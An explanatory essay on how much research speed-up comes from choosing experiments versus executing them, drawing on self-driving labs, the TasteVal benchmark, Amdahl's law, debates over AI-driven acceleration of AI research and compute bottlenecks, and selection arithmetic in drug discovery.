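# How Much Research Speed Comes from Choosing Experiments and How Much from Carrying Them Out

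## What is the difference between choosing an experiment and carrying it out?

Experimental research is a loop in which somebody decides what to try next, prepares it, runs it, looks at the result and decides again. A project can finish early because it needed fewer rounds or because each round took less time. For example, a chemist can save rounds by finding the right solvent on the tenth attempt instead of the sixtieth, or shorten each round by buying a robot that mixes samples overnight.

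Experiment selection is deciding which experiment to do next, given what the researcher knows so far. Carrying out the experiment, or execution, is everything between that decision and the result. Execution consists of implementation, which is preparatory work such as writing code, building apparatus or mixing samples, and the run itself, during which there is often little to do but wait.

### One loop in a chemistry laboratory

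In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment and machines carry it out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) breaks this cycle into steps: represent current knowledge, select an experiment, translate it into a protocol that machines can follow, execute the protocol, analyse the data and update the model.

Clio, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University, is a convenient example because it is easy to see where each of these steps ends and the next begins. Dave, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation*, used it to search for a battery electrolyte (the liquid that carries lithium ions between the electrodes) with high conductivity. People made the large choices before the robot started. They picked three solvents and one salt, set the range for each, and chose to maximise conductivity.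 That left a grid of more than 1,000 possible mixtures.

After a handful of random mixtures, a planning program named Dragonfly typically chose each new mixture by Bayesian optimisation. It fitted a statistical model to the conductivities on record, used the model to get a prediction and an uncertainty for the untried mixtures, and picked one that looked good or was uncertain enough to be worth testing. Selection ended when Dragonfly sent off a recipe. Implementation began when conversion code turned the recipe into volumes of stock solution, which pumps then dosed into a vessel for mixing. The run began when the liquid entered the measuring chamber. Afterwards, Clio rinsed itself with solvent, and the conductivity went back to Dragonfly.

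Clio tested 42 mixtures in two working days. It measured each one three times to guard against traces of the previous mixture, so this could count as either 42 experiments or 126. Either count works as long as both sides of a comparison use the same one.

The time per experiment can include a good deal besides making the sample. In *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023), a robot that mixes colours ran for 8 hours and 12 minutes without human help, at about 4 minutes per colour. Transfers took 3 hours and 2 minutes of that total, and making the samples took the rest.

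### One loop in an AI laboratory

In AI research, carrying out an experiment mostly means writing and running code, often to train a model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents a test that separates this work from choosing the experiment. A "Researcher", either an AI model or a human expert, decides on the experiments but may not write or run any experiment code. A "Coder", always the same AI coding agent, implements what the Researcher describes but may not make research decisions.

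In their sample task, the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small language model learns as much as possible from them. The Researcher first describes a baseline with an equal share for each language, no filtering and default settings. Selection ends when the Researcher submits this description. In the implementation stage, the Coder writes the code that assembles the text. The run starts when the Coder launches the training script, and the Researcher can then watch the training curves, plan ahead or cancel. Once training finishes, the Coder scores the model and writes a report without conclusions, and the Researcher interprets the result.

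Two rules keep the Researcher's job separate from the Coder's. If a description leaves out an important detail, the Coder must mark the experiment as failed instead of filling the gap with its own judgement. If the Researcher starts to dictate code, a monitoring program rejects the description. In ordinary work, one person often does both jobs and makes small research decisions while coding, and nobody marks where one job ends.

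Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, found much the same when he interviewed eight AI researchers about their daily work. They moved back and forth between the stages, and a bug found while coding could start a smaller loop with its own hypothesis and test. Six of the eight stressed the importance of planning and hypothesis creation, though their accounts suggest that these take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and potentially time-consuming, and one estimated about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Owen files coding under "designing experiments", which can mislead, because most coding comes after the choice of experiment and is implementation. The sample is small, and the interviews date from 2024; the Coder in TasteVal now does this kind of engineering without a person.

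### What research taste covers

Researchers often use "taste" to mean good judgement about what to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. In their test, the Researcher gets a fixed problem, so the test measures design and interpretation but not the ability to pick problems.

Some researchers use "taste" for nearly every judgement call in a project, including which odd result to chase and how to present the findings. Others use it only for a learned feel for which experiments will be informative, and treat learning from the results as a separate ability. All of these definitions include choosing experiments, but they differ on what else counts, so two people who disagree about whether an AI system has good taste may be talking about different skills.

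Dividing research into three factors sharpens the distinction between choosing an experiment and carrying it out. Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight the researcher draws from a given experiment. Exploration quality is how informative the chosen experiments are. Suppose two chemists look at the same ten measurements and only one notices a trend that rules out half the remaining mixtures. That chemist has better modelling efficiency, although neither chose better experiments.

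In symbols, let a goal require an amount of learning *K*. Let each experiment offer an amount *q*, of which the researcher extracts a fraction *m*, and let the laboratory complete *r* experiments a day. Then

number of experiments = *K* / (*q* × *m*)

days needed = *K* / (*q* × *m* × *r*)

Doubling *q*, *m* or *r* halves the time. The formula treats learning as steady, although researchers often learn more from early experiments than from late ones, but it still shows what each factor affects. Throughput changes how fast experiments are done, while exploration quality and modelling efficiency change how many are needed. People often lump the latter two together as "sample efficiency".

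A drop in the number of experiments is not necessarily due to better choices. Clio's statistical model was used both to interpret earlier results and to guide the choice of the next mixture, so we can't tell from the count of 42 mixtures alone whether the interpretation or the choice contributed more.

### The arithmetic of a speed-up

The basic identity is short:

time to a result = number of experiments × time per experiment

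It holds exactly when experiments run one after another and the time per experiment is the average time from one decision to the next, including time spent thinking. When thinking takes little time compared with preparing and running the experiment, as Owen's interviews suggest was true for his researchers, the time per experiment is nearly all execution.

A TasteVal attempt ends after 40 hours of use on a single H100 (a graphics processor for AI work) or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Thinking and coding while the processor sits idle do not count towards the 40 hours, so an attempt that uses up its processor time may have taken up to 80 hours more. A saving in processor time is therefore a poor measure of how long the implementation took.

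Suppose a goal requires 60 experiments that take one day each. Choosing better experiments reduces the number needed to 10, and better equipment reduces the time for each to a tenth of a day. The work then takes one day instead of 60, so it is 60 times faster, with a factor of 6 from choice and a factor of 10 from execution.

Dividing the credit by days saved gives different answers depending on which improvement is counted first, even though the laboratory is the same. If better choice is counted first, it cuts 60 days to 10 and saves 50 of the 59 days, or 85%. If faster execution is counted first, it cuts 60 days to 6, and better choice then saves only 5 of the 59 days, or 8%.

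Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln 60 = ln 6 + ln 10

4.09 = 1.79 + 2.30

Choice contributes ln 6 / ln 60, or about 44%, and execution the other 56%, in whichever order the improvements came. Another way to picture it is to count doublings. A 60-fold speed-up is about 5.9 doublings, of which choice supplied 2.6 and execution 3.3. (The tidy split does assume that better choice leaves the time per experiment alone, and the other way round; where the two interact, the shares are no longer unique.)

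The 44% also depends on who would otherwise have chosen the experiments. Suppose 60 is the number of experiments needed when choosing at random. If an expert would need only 20, still at a day each, the new method is only twice as good at choosing as the expert.

| Who chose before | Experiments needed before | Total speed-up | Share due to choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60 | 60-fold | 44% |
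| An expert | 20 | 20-fold | 23% |
| An expert as good as the new method | 10 | 10-fold | 0% |

The share of the speedup that comes from choosing experiments can be negative. If an expert needs only 8 experiments, fewer than the new method, then the new method is faster only because it carries out experiments faster. Comparing the method with random choice measures the value of choosing carefully, but before buying a new method it is usually more useful to compare it with an expert, which shows what it would add to present practice.

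The Clio project shows how much the result depends on what the system is compared with. *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, splits efficiency in the same way as the identity. The team estimated that Clio needs about a third fewer working days than a graduate student to run the same 40 experiments, a factor of 1.5. A coarse grid of the kind a person might run needs about three times as many samples as Clio to reach the same target. Multiplying the two factors gives roughly 4.5, with choice responsible for about 73% on the logarithmic scale. The team's own overall figure was lower, at approximately 3. Clio's two days are a 30-fold gain over an exhaustive search of all 1,000 mixtures, which the team estimated would take 60 days.

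The team compared the 2022 version with yet another baseline, random search on the same robot, and calculated a sixfold gain from simulated searches. Because both sides use the same robot, all of that gain comes from the planner. I would be wary of any headline number for such a system that is reported without its baseline.

Running experiments in parallel complicates the identity. The time per experiment becomes the total time divided by the number completed, which is the inverse of throughput. But ten experiments run at once differ from ten run in a row, because nobody can use the result of the first to choose the second. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, whereas a bigger computing cluster only allows more experiments per round. Their test allows one experiment at a time.

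### What speed leaves out

Speed here means how soon somebody reaches a given goal. The quality of the final result needs a separate measure. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate figures for how much faster a method is than a reference strategy and how much better its results are.

A planner can save many experiments without finding a much better result. In the simulations by Dave and colleagues, the planner took on average a sixth as many experiments as random search to get within about 2% of the best conductivity. Yet after the same number of experiments, the planner's best mixture was at most 5% better. Conductivity varies smoothly across these mixtures and many of them are good, so even random search soon finds a decent one. The sixfold saving therefore matters only if someone needs the last few per cent of conductivity.

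Jaffe and Sherburn likewise score speed and quality separately. In their example, a model takes 20 processor-hours to match the result an expert reached in 40, and finishes with a score of 1.5 on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The model counts as twice as efficient with computing power. A model that matched the expert at 20 hours and then stopped improving would also count as twice as efficient.

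Reaching a target quickly is also little evidence that it was the right target. The Clio team wanted a battery that charges fast and used conductivity as a stand-in. To check it, a person had to take the promising electrolytes out of the robot and inject them by hand into small battery cells. After fast charging, the best cell with one of Clio's electrolytes delivered 13% more capacity than the best cell with the standard mixture. The two working days include only the search for conductivity, not this testing.

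## How far can research speed up if only one step gets faster?

Clio took two working days to search for a good electrolyte, but a person then had to put the best candidates into battery cells by hand, and a faster robot would not have shortened that job. Whichever part of the work stays slow limits the speed of the whole. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to the rule for working out the limit:

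*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Amdahl's law is *S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *S* is how many times faster the whole becomes, *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The denominator is the new total time as a share of the old, with 1 − *p* for the part that stays the same and *p*/*s* for the part that speeds up.

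Suppose one round of the research loop takes ten days. The experiment runs for four of them, and the researcher spends the other six choosing it, preparing it and analysing the result. An AI system speeds up the researcher's work but not the run, so *p* is 0.6.

| Speed-up of the researcher's work (*s*) | Length of one round | Speed-up of the round (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 days | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 days | 2.2 |
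| 100 | 4.06 days | 2.46 |
| Instant | 4 days | 2.5 |

Even if every step except the run becomes instant, a round still takes four days, so research can go at most 2.5 times faster. Making the other steps ten times faster already achieves most of that gain.

### Why needing fewer experiments is different

The calculation above covers a single round, and a project has many. If better choice means that the project needs *c* times fewer rounds, the two gains multiply:

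total speed-up = *c* / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Say the project originally takes ten rounds, or 100 days. Making everything except the runs instant cuts it to 40 days. If the AI system also chooses experiments so well that five rounds are enough, the project takes 20 days, and the speed-up doubles from 2.5 to 5 times. Better choices reduce the time spent waiting for runs because fewer runs are needed, while faster coding can't reduce that time.

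Choosing experiments takes little time, but choosing them well can save a lot of it by reducing how many are needed. If a researcher spends half a day of each ten-day round choosing what to do next, a machine that makes the same decisions instantly speeds up the project by only about 5%. If the machine instead takes as long as she does to choose but needs half as many experiments, the project goes twice as fast.

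Better choice of experiments can remove only so many rounds, because some questions need a minimum number of results in sequence. To breed a mouse with several altered genes, for example, a laboratory may need several generations, and each has to grow up before the laboratory can breed the next. Suppose the ten-round project contains a chain of four experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Better choice can then save at most six rounds. With four-day runs the project takes at least 16 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 6.25 times. The experiments in the chain can't run in parallel, so once only the chain is left, the project can get faster only through shorter runs.

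Each experiment also yields limited information. A researcher can't count on an experiment with two possible outcomes to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates. Finding the right one among 1,000 can therefore take ten experiments, however well she chooses them.

### Delays outside the loop

Choosing experiments better saves only the time that depends on the number of rounds. Some delays occur once per project, and in laboratory science they can be long. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (Blekhman, 2026) describes these delays in biomedical research. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Ethics approval for work on people or animals takes many months, and so do the legal agreements that let universities share data and materials. Revising a paper for a journal can take years.

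Other delays recur with each new experiment. Cells have to grow, sequencing machines have queues, and breeding mice to the right genotype takes many months. In some disease models, the first useful reading comes only after the animals have aged.

Blekhman applies Amdahl's law to research. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the time spent producing the hypothesis. A better hypothesis might make a year of mouse experiments unnecessary. If a laboratory usually needs several funded projects to find one that works, choosing better projects also reduces the number of grant applications needed.

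Within one project, though, the once-only delays stay put. Imagine a project that takes four years: 15 months to get the grant, nine months for approvals and publication, and 24 months for the research loop. Needing half as many experiments cuts the total from 48 months to 36, which is only 1.3 times faster. Even a project that needed no experiments at all would take 24 months. (These figures are invented, apart from the 15 months, which is the middle of Blekhman's range. His essay doesn't include a measured breakdown, and a laboratory can also work on other projects while it waits for a grant.)

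Some companies are trying to shorten the slow parts. Capable, a startup in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that only one of its six components is AI drug design. The company reduced the time by building its own animal facility, arranging approval of its protocols in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. The gain is in execution, and much of it comes from organisation rather than technology.

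### The argument over AI 2027

AI research has no animal experiments to wait for, but people disagree about how much of it would stay slow. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes how AI might come to improve itself. Its median estimates imply that people working without AI tools or more computing power would need well over a century to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the forecast, AI shortens this to a few years. AI that can do all the coding speeds up progress 5 times, AI that can do the whole job of the best researcher speeds it up 25 times, and later systems reach 250 and then 2,000 times.

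Steve Newman (2025) objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that speed-ups this large require nearly every activity in AI research to get faster. By Amdahl's law, research can't speed up 2,000-fold if more than 0.05% of the original work, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year, stays at its old speed.

The forecasters had anticipated the objection. They asked readers to imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but worse than people at implementing them. In their example, implementation takes half of researchers' time and doesn't get any faster. They argued that research could still go more than twice as fast because the experiments would be so much better. The factor *c* in the formula above represents this improvement.

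Newman thought progress depended on more than good choices and fast implementation. People who build AI models also collect and clean data, design tests, manage large training runs and check for safety problems, and choosing better experiments doesn't necessarily shorten any of that work. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it became good at implementing them, so it might not yet help with those choices when coding gets fast. One of the forecasters replied that he expected a smaller gap, partly because coding tasks that take people months are also vague and hard to check.

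In the comments under his post, Newman gave a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI helps greatly with 190 of them but not at all with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can speed up at most 100 times. He added that excellent choices of experiments could partly compensate for this limit.

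Much of the disagreement was about definitions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that each milestone in the forecast is defined by the AI's weakest relevant skill. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do everything the best human researchers do, only faster, so by definition the ten leftover activities in Newman's example would not exist. In that example, an AI that was only as good as people at the last ten activities but worked 30 times faster would raise the limit on the speedup from 100 to 3,000.

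Newman answered that speed is no use when the output is bad. If AI systems can't choose experiments well, running a huge number of them quickly may be worth little, and people would still have to choose them. This seems right for the years before an AI reaches the milestone, which may matter more to anyone planning ahead.

In another reply, a commenter used pure mathematics as a test case. He imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than normal. Mathematics also involves many different activities, but he argued that progress would surely be more than 1,000 times faster. If AI research is different, the limit must be something other than the researchers' thinking, and the obvious candidate is compute for experiments. He guessed that much better research taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute over 100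 times more useful. He extrapolated this from another guess, that the best employee at an AI company uses compute about ten times as effectively as the median one.

In a follow-up, Newman accepted that he had misread the milestones and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would hold back progress after each one. But if an AI has to be good at nearly everything to count as a superhuman researcher, people may take longer to build it than he had assumed. He was still not convinced that the largest speed-ups were possible while compute, data and the supply of human experts stayed roughly the same. He wanted evidence of how much more an AI with superhuman taste could learn from each experiment.

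### How well can thinking replace computing power?

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. For AI research it looks like this:

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is experiment compute, and *L* is cognitive labour, meaning all the thinking and coding done by people and AI systems. The weight *α* sets how much compute matters relative to labour. *Y*, *K* and *L* are multiples of today's levels, so *K* = 1 and *L* = 1 give *Y* = 1.

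The parameter *ρ* sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At *ρ* = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As *ρ* falls towards minus infinity, they become useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of its two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

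Amdahl's law is the special case where *ρ* = −1, or *σ* = ½. Keeping compute at its present level (*K* = 1), the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (*α* + (1 − *α*)/*L*)

This is the same expression as before, with *α* as the share of time that stays unchanged and *L* as the speed-up of everything else. Here extra labour speeds up only its own steps.

When *ρ* is between −1 and 0, extra labour helps more than that, but the pace of progress still has a ceiling. It approaches *α*^(1/*ρ*) as labour grows without limit and compute stays fixed. The table shows this ceiling for equal weights and for the 40% in the ten-day example.

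| *ρ* | *σ* | Ceiling if *α* = 0.5 | Ceiling if *α* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 0.50 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 6.25 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 98 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | about 9,500 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

A small change in *ρ* near zero changes the ceiling enormously. Labour that makes runs fewer, smaller or shorter would push *ρ* up from −1. This includes choosing better experiments, stopping hopeless runs early and writing code that runs faster. But the formula puts all of these into *L*, so even a perfect estimate of *ρ* would not separate the contribution of choice from that of implementation.

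The same function can describe tasks that only people can do, like Newman's last ten activities. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which it can't. If a share *h* of the tasks is left to people, then even with unlimited AI labour, research can go at most

(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

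times as fast as people alone could manage. Here *σ* measures how well one task can make up for another. Suppose people still have to do half the tasks. At *σ* = ½ the limit is 4 times, although Amdahl's law gives only 2. The extra factor of 2 comes from moving people. Staff who no longer have to do the automated half can help with the other half, which then goes twice as fast. This assumes that they are useful there, and a spare programmer may not be much help with a legal agreement.

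Tadepalli's preferred value for *σ* is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. If people still do half the tasks, a value of 0.61 limits the speedup to about 6 times. The value comes from an existing economic model of AI, not from observing researchers, and Tadepalli leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments holds back progress.

### Is compute a hard limit?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued that a shortage of experiment compute could stop AI from rapidly improving itself. It had no estimate of *ρ* for AI research, so it used American manufacturing as a guide, where the elasticity is about 0.7 and *ρ* is therefore about −0.4. With equal weights and no additional compute, progress could be at most about 6 times faster than today.

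Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that *ρ* for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, although economic estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about 2, while AI could multiply cognitive labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. AI systems that think quickly might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

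These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't show what the right figure is. To find it, Davidson relies more on what researchers could do with plenty of labour. They could design much better experiments, test ideas on smaller models and end runs as soon as the answer is clear. They could also make the algorithms more efficient. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability without buying more chips.

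A sceptic can answer that progress depends much more on near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs, than on small ones. More efficient algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because the largest runs grow more ambitious at the same rate. Davidson points out that the number the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, since training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is evidence against a strict limit, but it isn't decisive, because the number of researchers grew a great deal over the same period and a leading company may have kept up its own supply of large experiments by spending more.

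Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. He thinks that if trillions of brilliant AI researchers started work tomorrow, progress would surely be more than 10 times faster. He based this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't hold up progress in the early stages, because values of *ρ* between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the results differ about threefold well before then. With 1,000 times as much labour and equal weights, progress is about 10 times faster at *ρ* = −0.2 and 32 times faster at *ρ* = 0. Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that AI could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year without more hardware.

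### What the spending of four AI companies shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will barely change the ratio. In symbols,

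ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *K* is experiment compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is the estimate of *σ*.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute at 2.58, which is far above 1 and means that each can easily replace the other. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

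Both versions use the same companies and the same spending, but they price the input differently. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows 100-fold, an experiment of frontier size becomes ten times more expensive. The companies were spending a growing share of their money on compute. If they wanted raw compute, they were shifting their spending toward something that had become cheaper, so it looks like a substitute for staff. If they wanted frontier experiments, they were shifting it toward something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

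We can't tell from the data which version is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to experiments each year, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company can run is constant. The second version of the regression also includes training compute. Their figure for experiment compute is a third of training compute, so it adds no information there, and the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much over time.

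The raw-compute estimate isn't very stable either. It ranges from 0.89 to 2.77 across the paper's checks, and the lowest value comes from calculating the price of compute differently. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the speedup. At 0.89, with equal weights, that ceiling would be far off, at over 300 times today's pace.

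*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI put 90% of its 2024 research and development compute into experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a released model, and 10% into final training runs. That split is nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. The two ratios may not cover the same things, and an error of the same factor every year would not affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates. But the gap shows how little anyone outside the AI companies knows about experiment compute, the main input. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how much they spend on it each year and in which areas.

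The choice between the two versions largely depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, raw compute is the right input, and researchers can learn a lot from a limited amount of it by choosing experiments carefully. Careful choice can't save as much compute if many ideas have to be tested at full size to see whether they work.

### What AI researchers expect

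Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews on this question with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of every employee appear at their company, each as capable as the original but thinking 30 times faster. Together, the copies provide 900 times as much cognitive labour as the employees. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on separate compute.

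The overall answer was that AI progress might go 2 to 20 times faster. Most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main obstacle. They also estimated how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if experiments never had bugs, were better designed, or were as small as possible.

| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments |
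|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | about 3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster |

The overall figures come from questions such as how long ten years of normal progress would take in the scenario, and some researchers gave different speed-ups for different periods. The figures are rough guesses and are not always consistent. Researcher 5 expected progress to be at least 3 times faster, but the three gains in Researcher 5's row multiply to less than 1.5. The interviewers also found all five researchers through their own professional networks, and warn that the group best represents people who expect rapid progress.

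The researchers' guesses vary so widely that they hardly narrow down *ρ*. With equal weights and fixed compute, 900 times as much labour doubles the pace of progress if *ρ* = −1 (Amdahl's law) and makes it 20 times faster if *ρ* is about −0.07. The guesses therefore cover nearly everything from a strict bottleneck to almost none.

They disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One said that designing experiments almost optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". One also argued that noise in the data limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so AI might gain a lot by picking more of the valuable ones.

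The researchers were also unsure how far small experiments can replace large ones. Small experiments are already standard practice, and they are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code, so faster coding would allow many more. But some techniques only work at scale. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Someone who tested the idea only on small models could have dropped it.

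Each researcher in the table also put the gain from better design fairly close to the gain from removing bugs, which is mostly a matter of implementation. This was true both of researchers who expected little gain and of those who expected a several-fold one.

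## When does better choice beat more experiments?

The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much AI could gain by choosing experiments better. Simple arithmetic shows what the gain depends on when a laboratory puts many candidates through a cheap test and sends the top scorer on to an expensive one. The laboratory can find a better candidate by increasing throughput to test more of them, or by using a first test that is better at identifying good ones.

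The quality of the test is its predictive validity, *r*, the correlation between candidates' test scores and their performance in the setting the test is meant to predict. Choosing the top scorer is no better than choosing at random when *r* = 0, and it guarantees the best of the tested candidates when *r* = 1.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose that scores and true values both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A candidate that scores *y* standard deviations above average will then be only *r* × *y* standard deviations above average in true value, because part of a high score is luck. If *M*(*n*) is the expected top score among *n* candidates, then

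expected true value of the top scorer = *r* × *M*(*n*)

*M* is 2.51 standard deviations for 100 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000, so testing ten times as many candidates improves the expected result by 29%, however good the test is. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the expected result by 20%.

With *r* = 0.6 and 100 candidates, the laboratory can expect a value of 0.6 × 2.51, or about 1.5. To get the same value with *r* = 0.5, it needs an *M* of 3.01, which takes about 460 candidates, nearly five times as many. Raising *r* by 0.1 is worth far more to a laboratory that starts with a poor test.

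| Improvement in *r* | Candidates the old test needs to match the new test on 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | about 2.2 million |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | about 1,400 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | about 460 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | about 250 |

A better test also helps a laboratory more if it already tests many candidates, because each further tenfold increase in candidates adds less to *M*. *M* rises by 0.73 between 100 and 1,000 candidates but by only 0.61 between 1,000 and 10,000. At 10,000 candidates, improving the test from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth as much as testing about 30 times as many candidates, compared with five times as many at 100 candidates.

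### When a few candidates are worth far more than the rest

Among real candidates, a few are often worth far more than a bell curve would predict. In Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom*, a consultancy report on drug companies' returns, one family of obesity and diabetes drugs accounts for 38% of the income forecast from the industry's late-stage drugs in 2025.

Suppose each standard deviation of quality makes a candidate ten times as valuable, and *r* is the correlation between test scores and quality. With 100 candidates, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected value of the top scorer by about 40%, while testing 1,000 candidates with *r* still at 0.5 more than doubles it. The better test is worth only about 2.6 times as many candidates, down from 4.6 times when value is proportional to quality. Its advantage shrinks because a candidate that turns out better than its score gains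 far more value than a disappointing one loses, and a less accurate test allows larger differences between score and quality. With 10,000 candidates, though, the better test is worth roughly ten times as many.

When a few possible results are far more valuable than the rest, choosing experiments better and running more of them both bring larger gains. In a small search, this favours running more experiments over choosing them better.

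### Cheaper tests, fewer drugs

Drug discovery is a good field for comparing better choice with more experiments, because its laboratory tests exist largely to decide which molecules to put through expensive trials in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes how much cheaper and faster the early work has become. In the 1980s and 1990s, chemists learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per person per year. The cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s.

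Over roughly the same period, from 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending halved about every nine years, a total fall of nearly 100-fold. Scannell had earlier named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip), with "Moore" spelled backwards. He told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that the figure has been roughly flat since 2010.

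### How Scannell and Bosley's model works

Scannell and Bosley start with a large pool of molecules, a few of which would win approval if somebody developed them fully. The molecules pass through discovery, animal and other preclinical tests, and clinical trials. Each stage lets through some share of the good molecules (the true positive rate, *TPR*) and some share of the bad ones (the false positive rate, *FPR*). After three stages,

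good-to-bad ratio at the end = ratio at the start × (*TPR*₁/*FPR*₁) × (*TPR*₂/*FPR*₂) × (*TPR*₃/*FPR*₃)

If a pool holds one good molecule for every 10,000 bad ones, and each stage passes half of the good and 5% of the bad, the ratio of good to bad improves tenfold at each stage. After three stages, there is one good molecule for every ten bad ones.

Those rates come from a model in which each molecule has a test score and a true value, both normally distributed, with correlation *r*. The company advances molecules that score above one threshold, and a molecule is good if its true value lies above another. A strict score threshold needs high throughput, because a company that advances only the top 1 in 1,000 has to test about 1,000 molecules for each one it advances.

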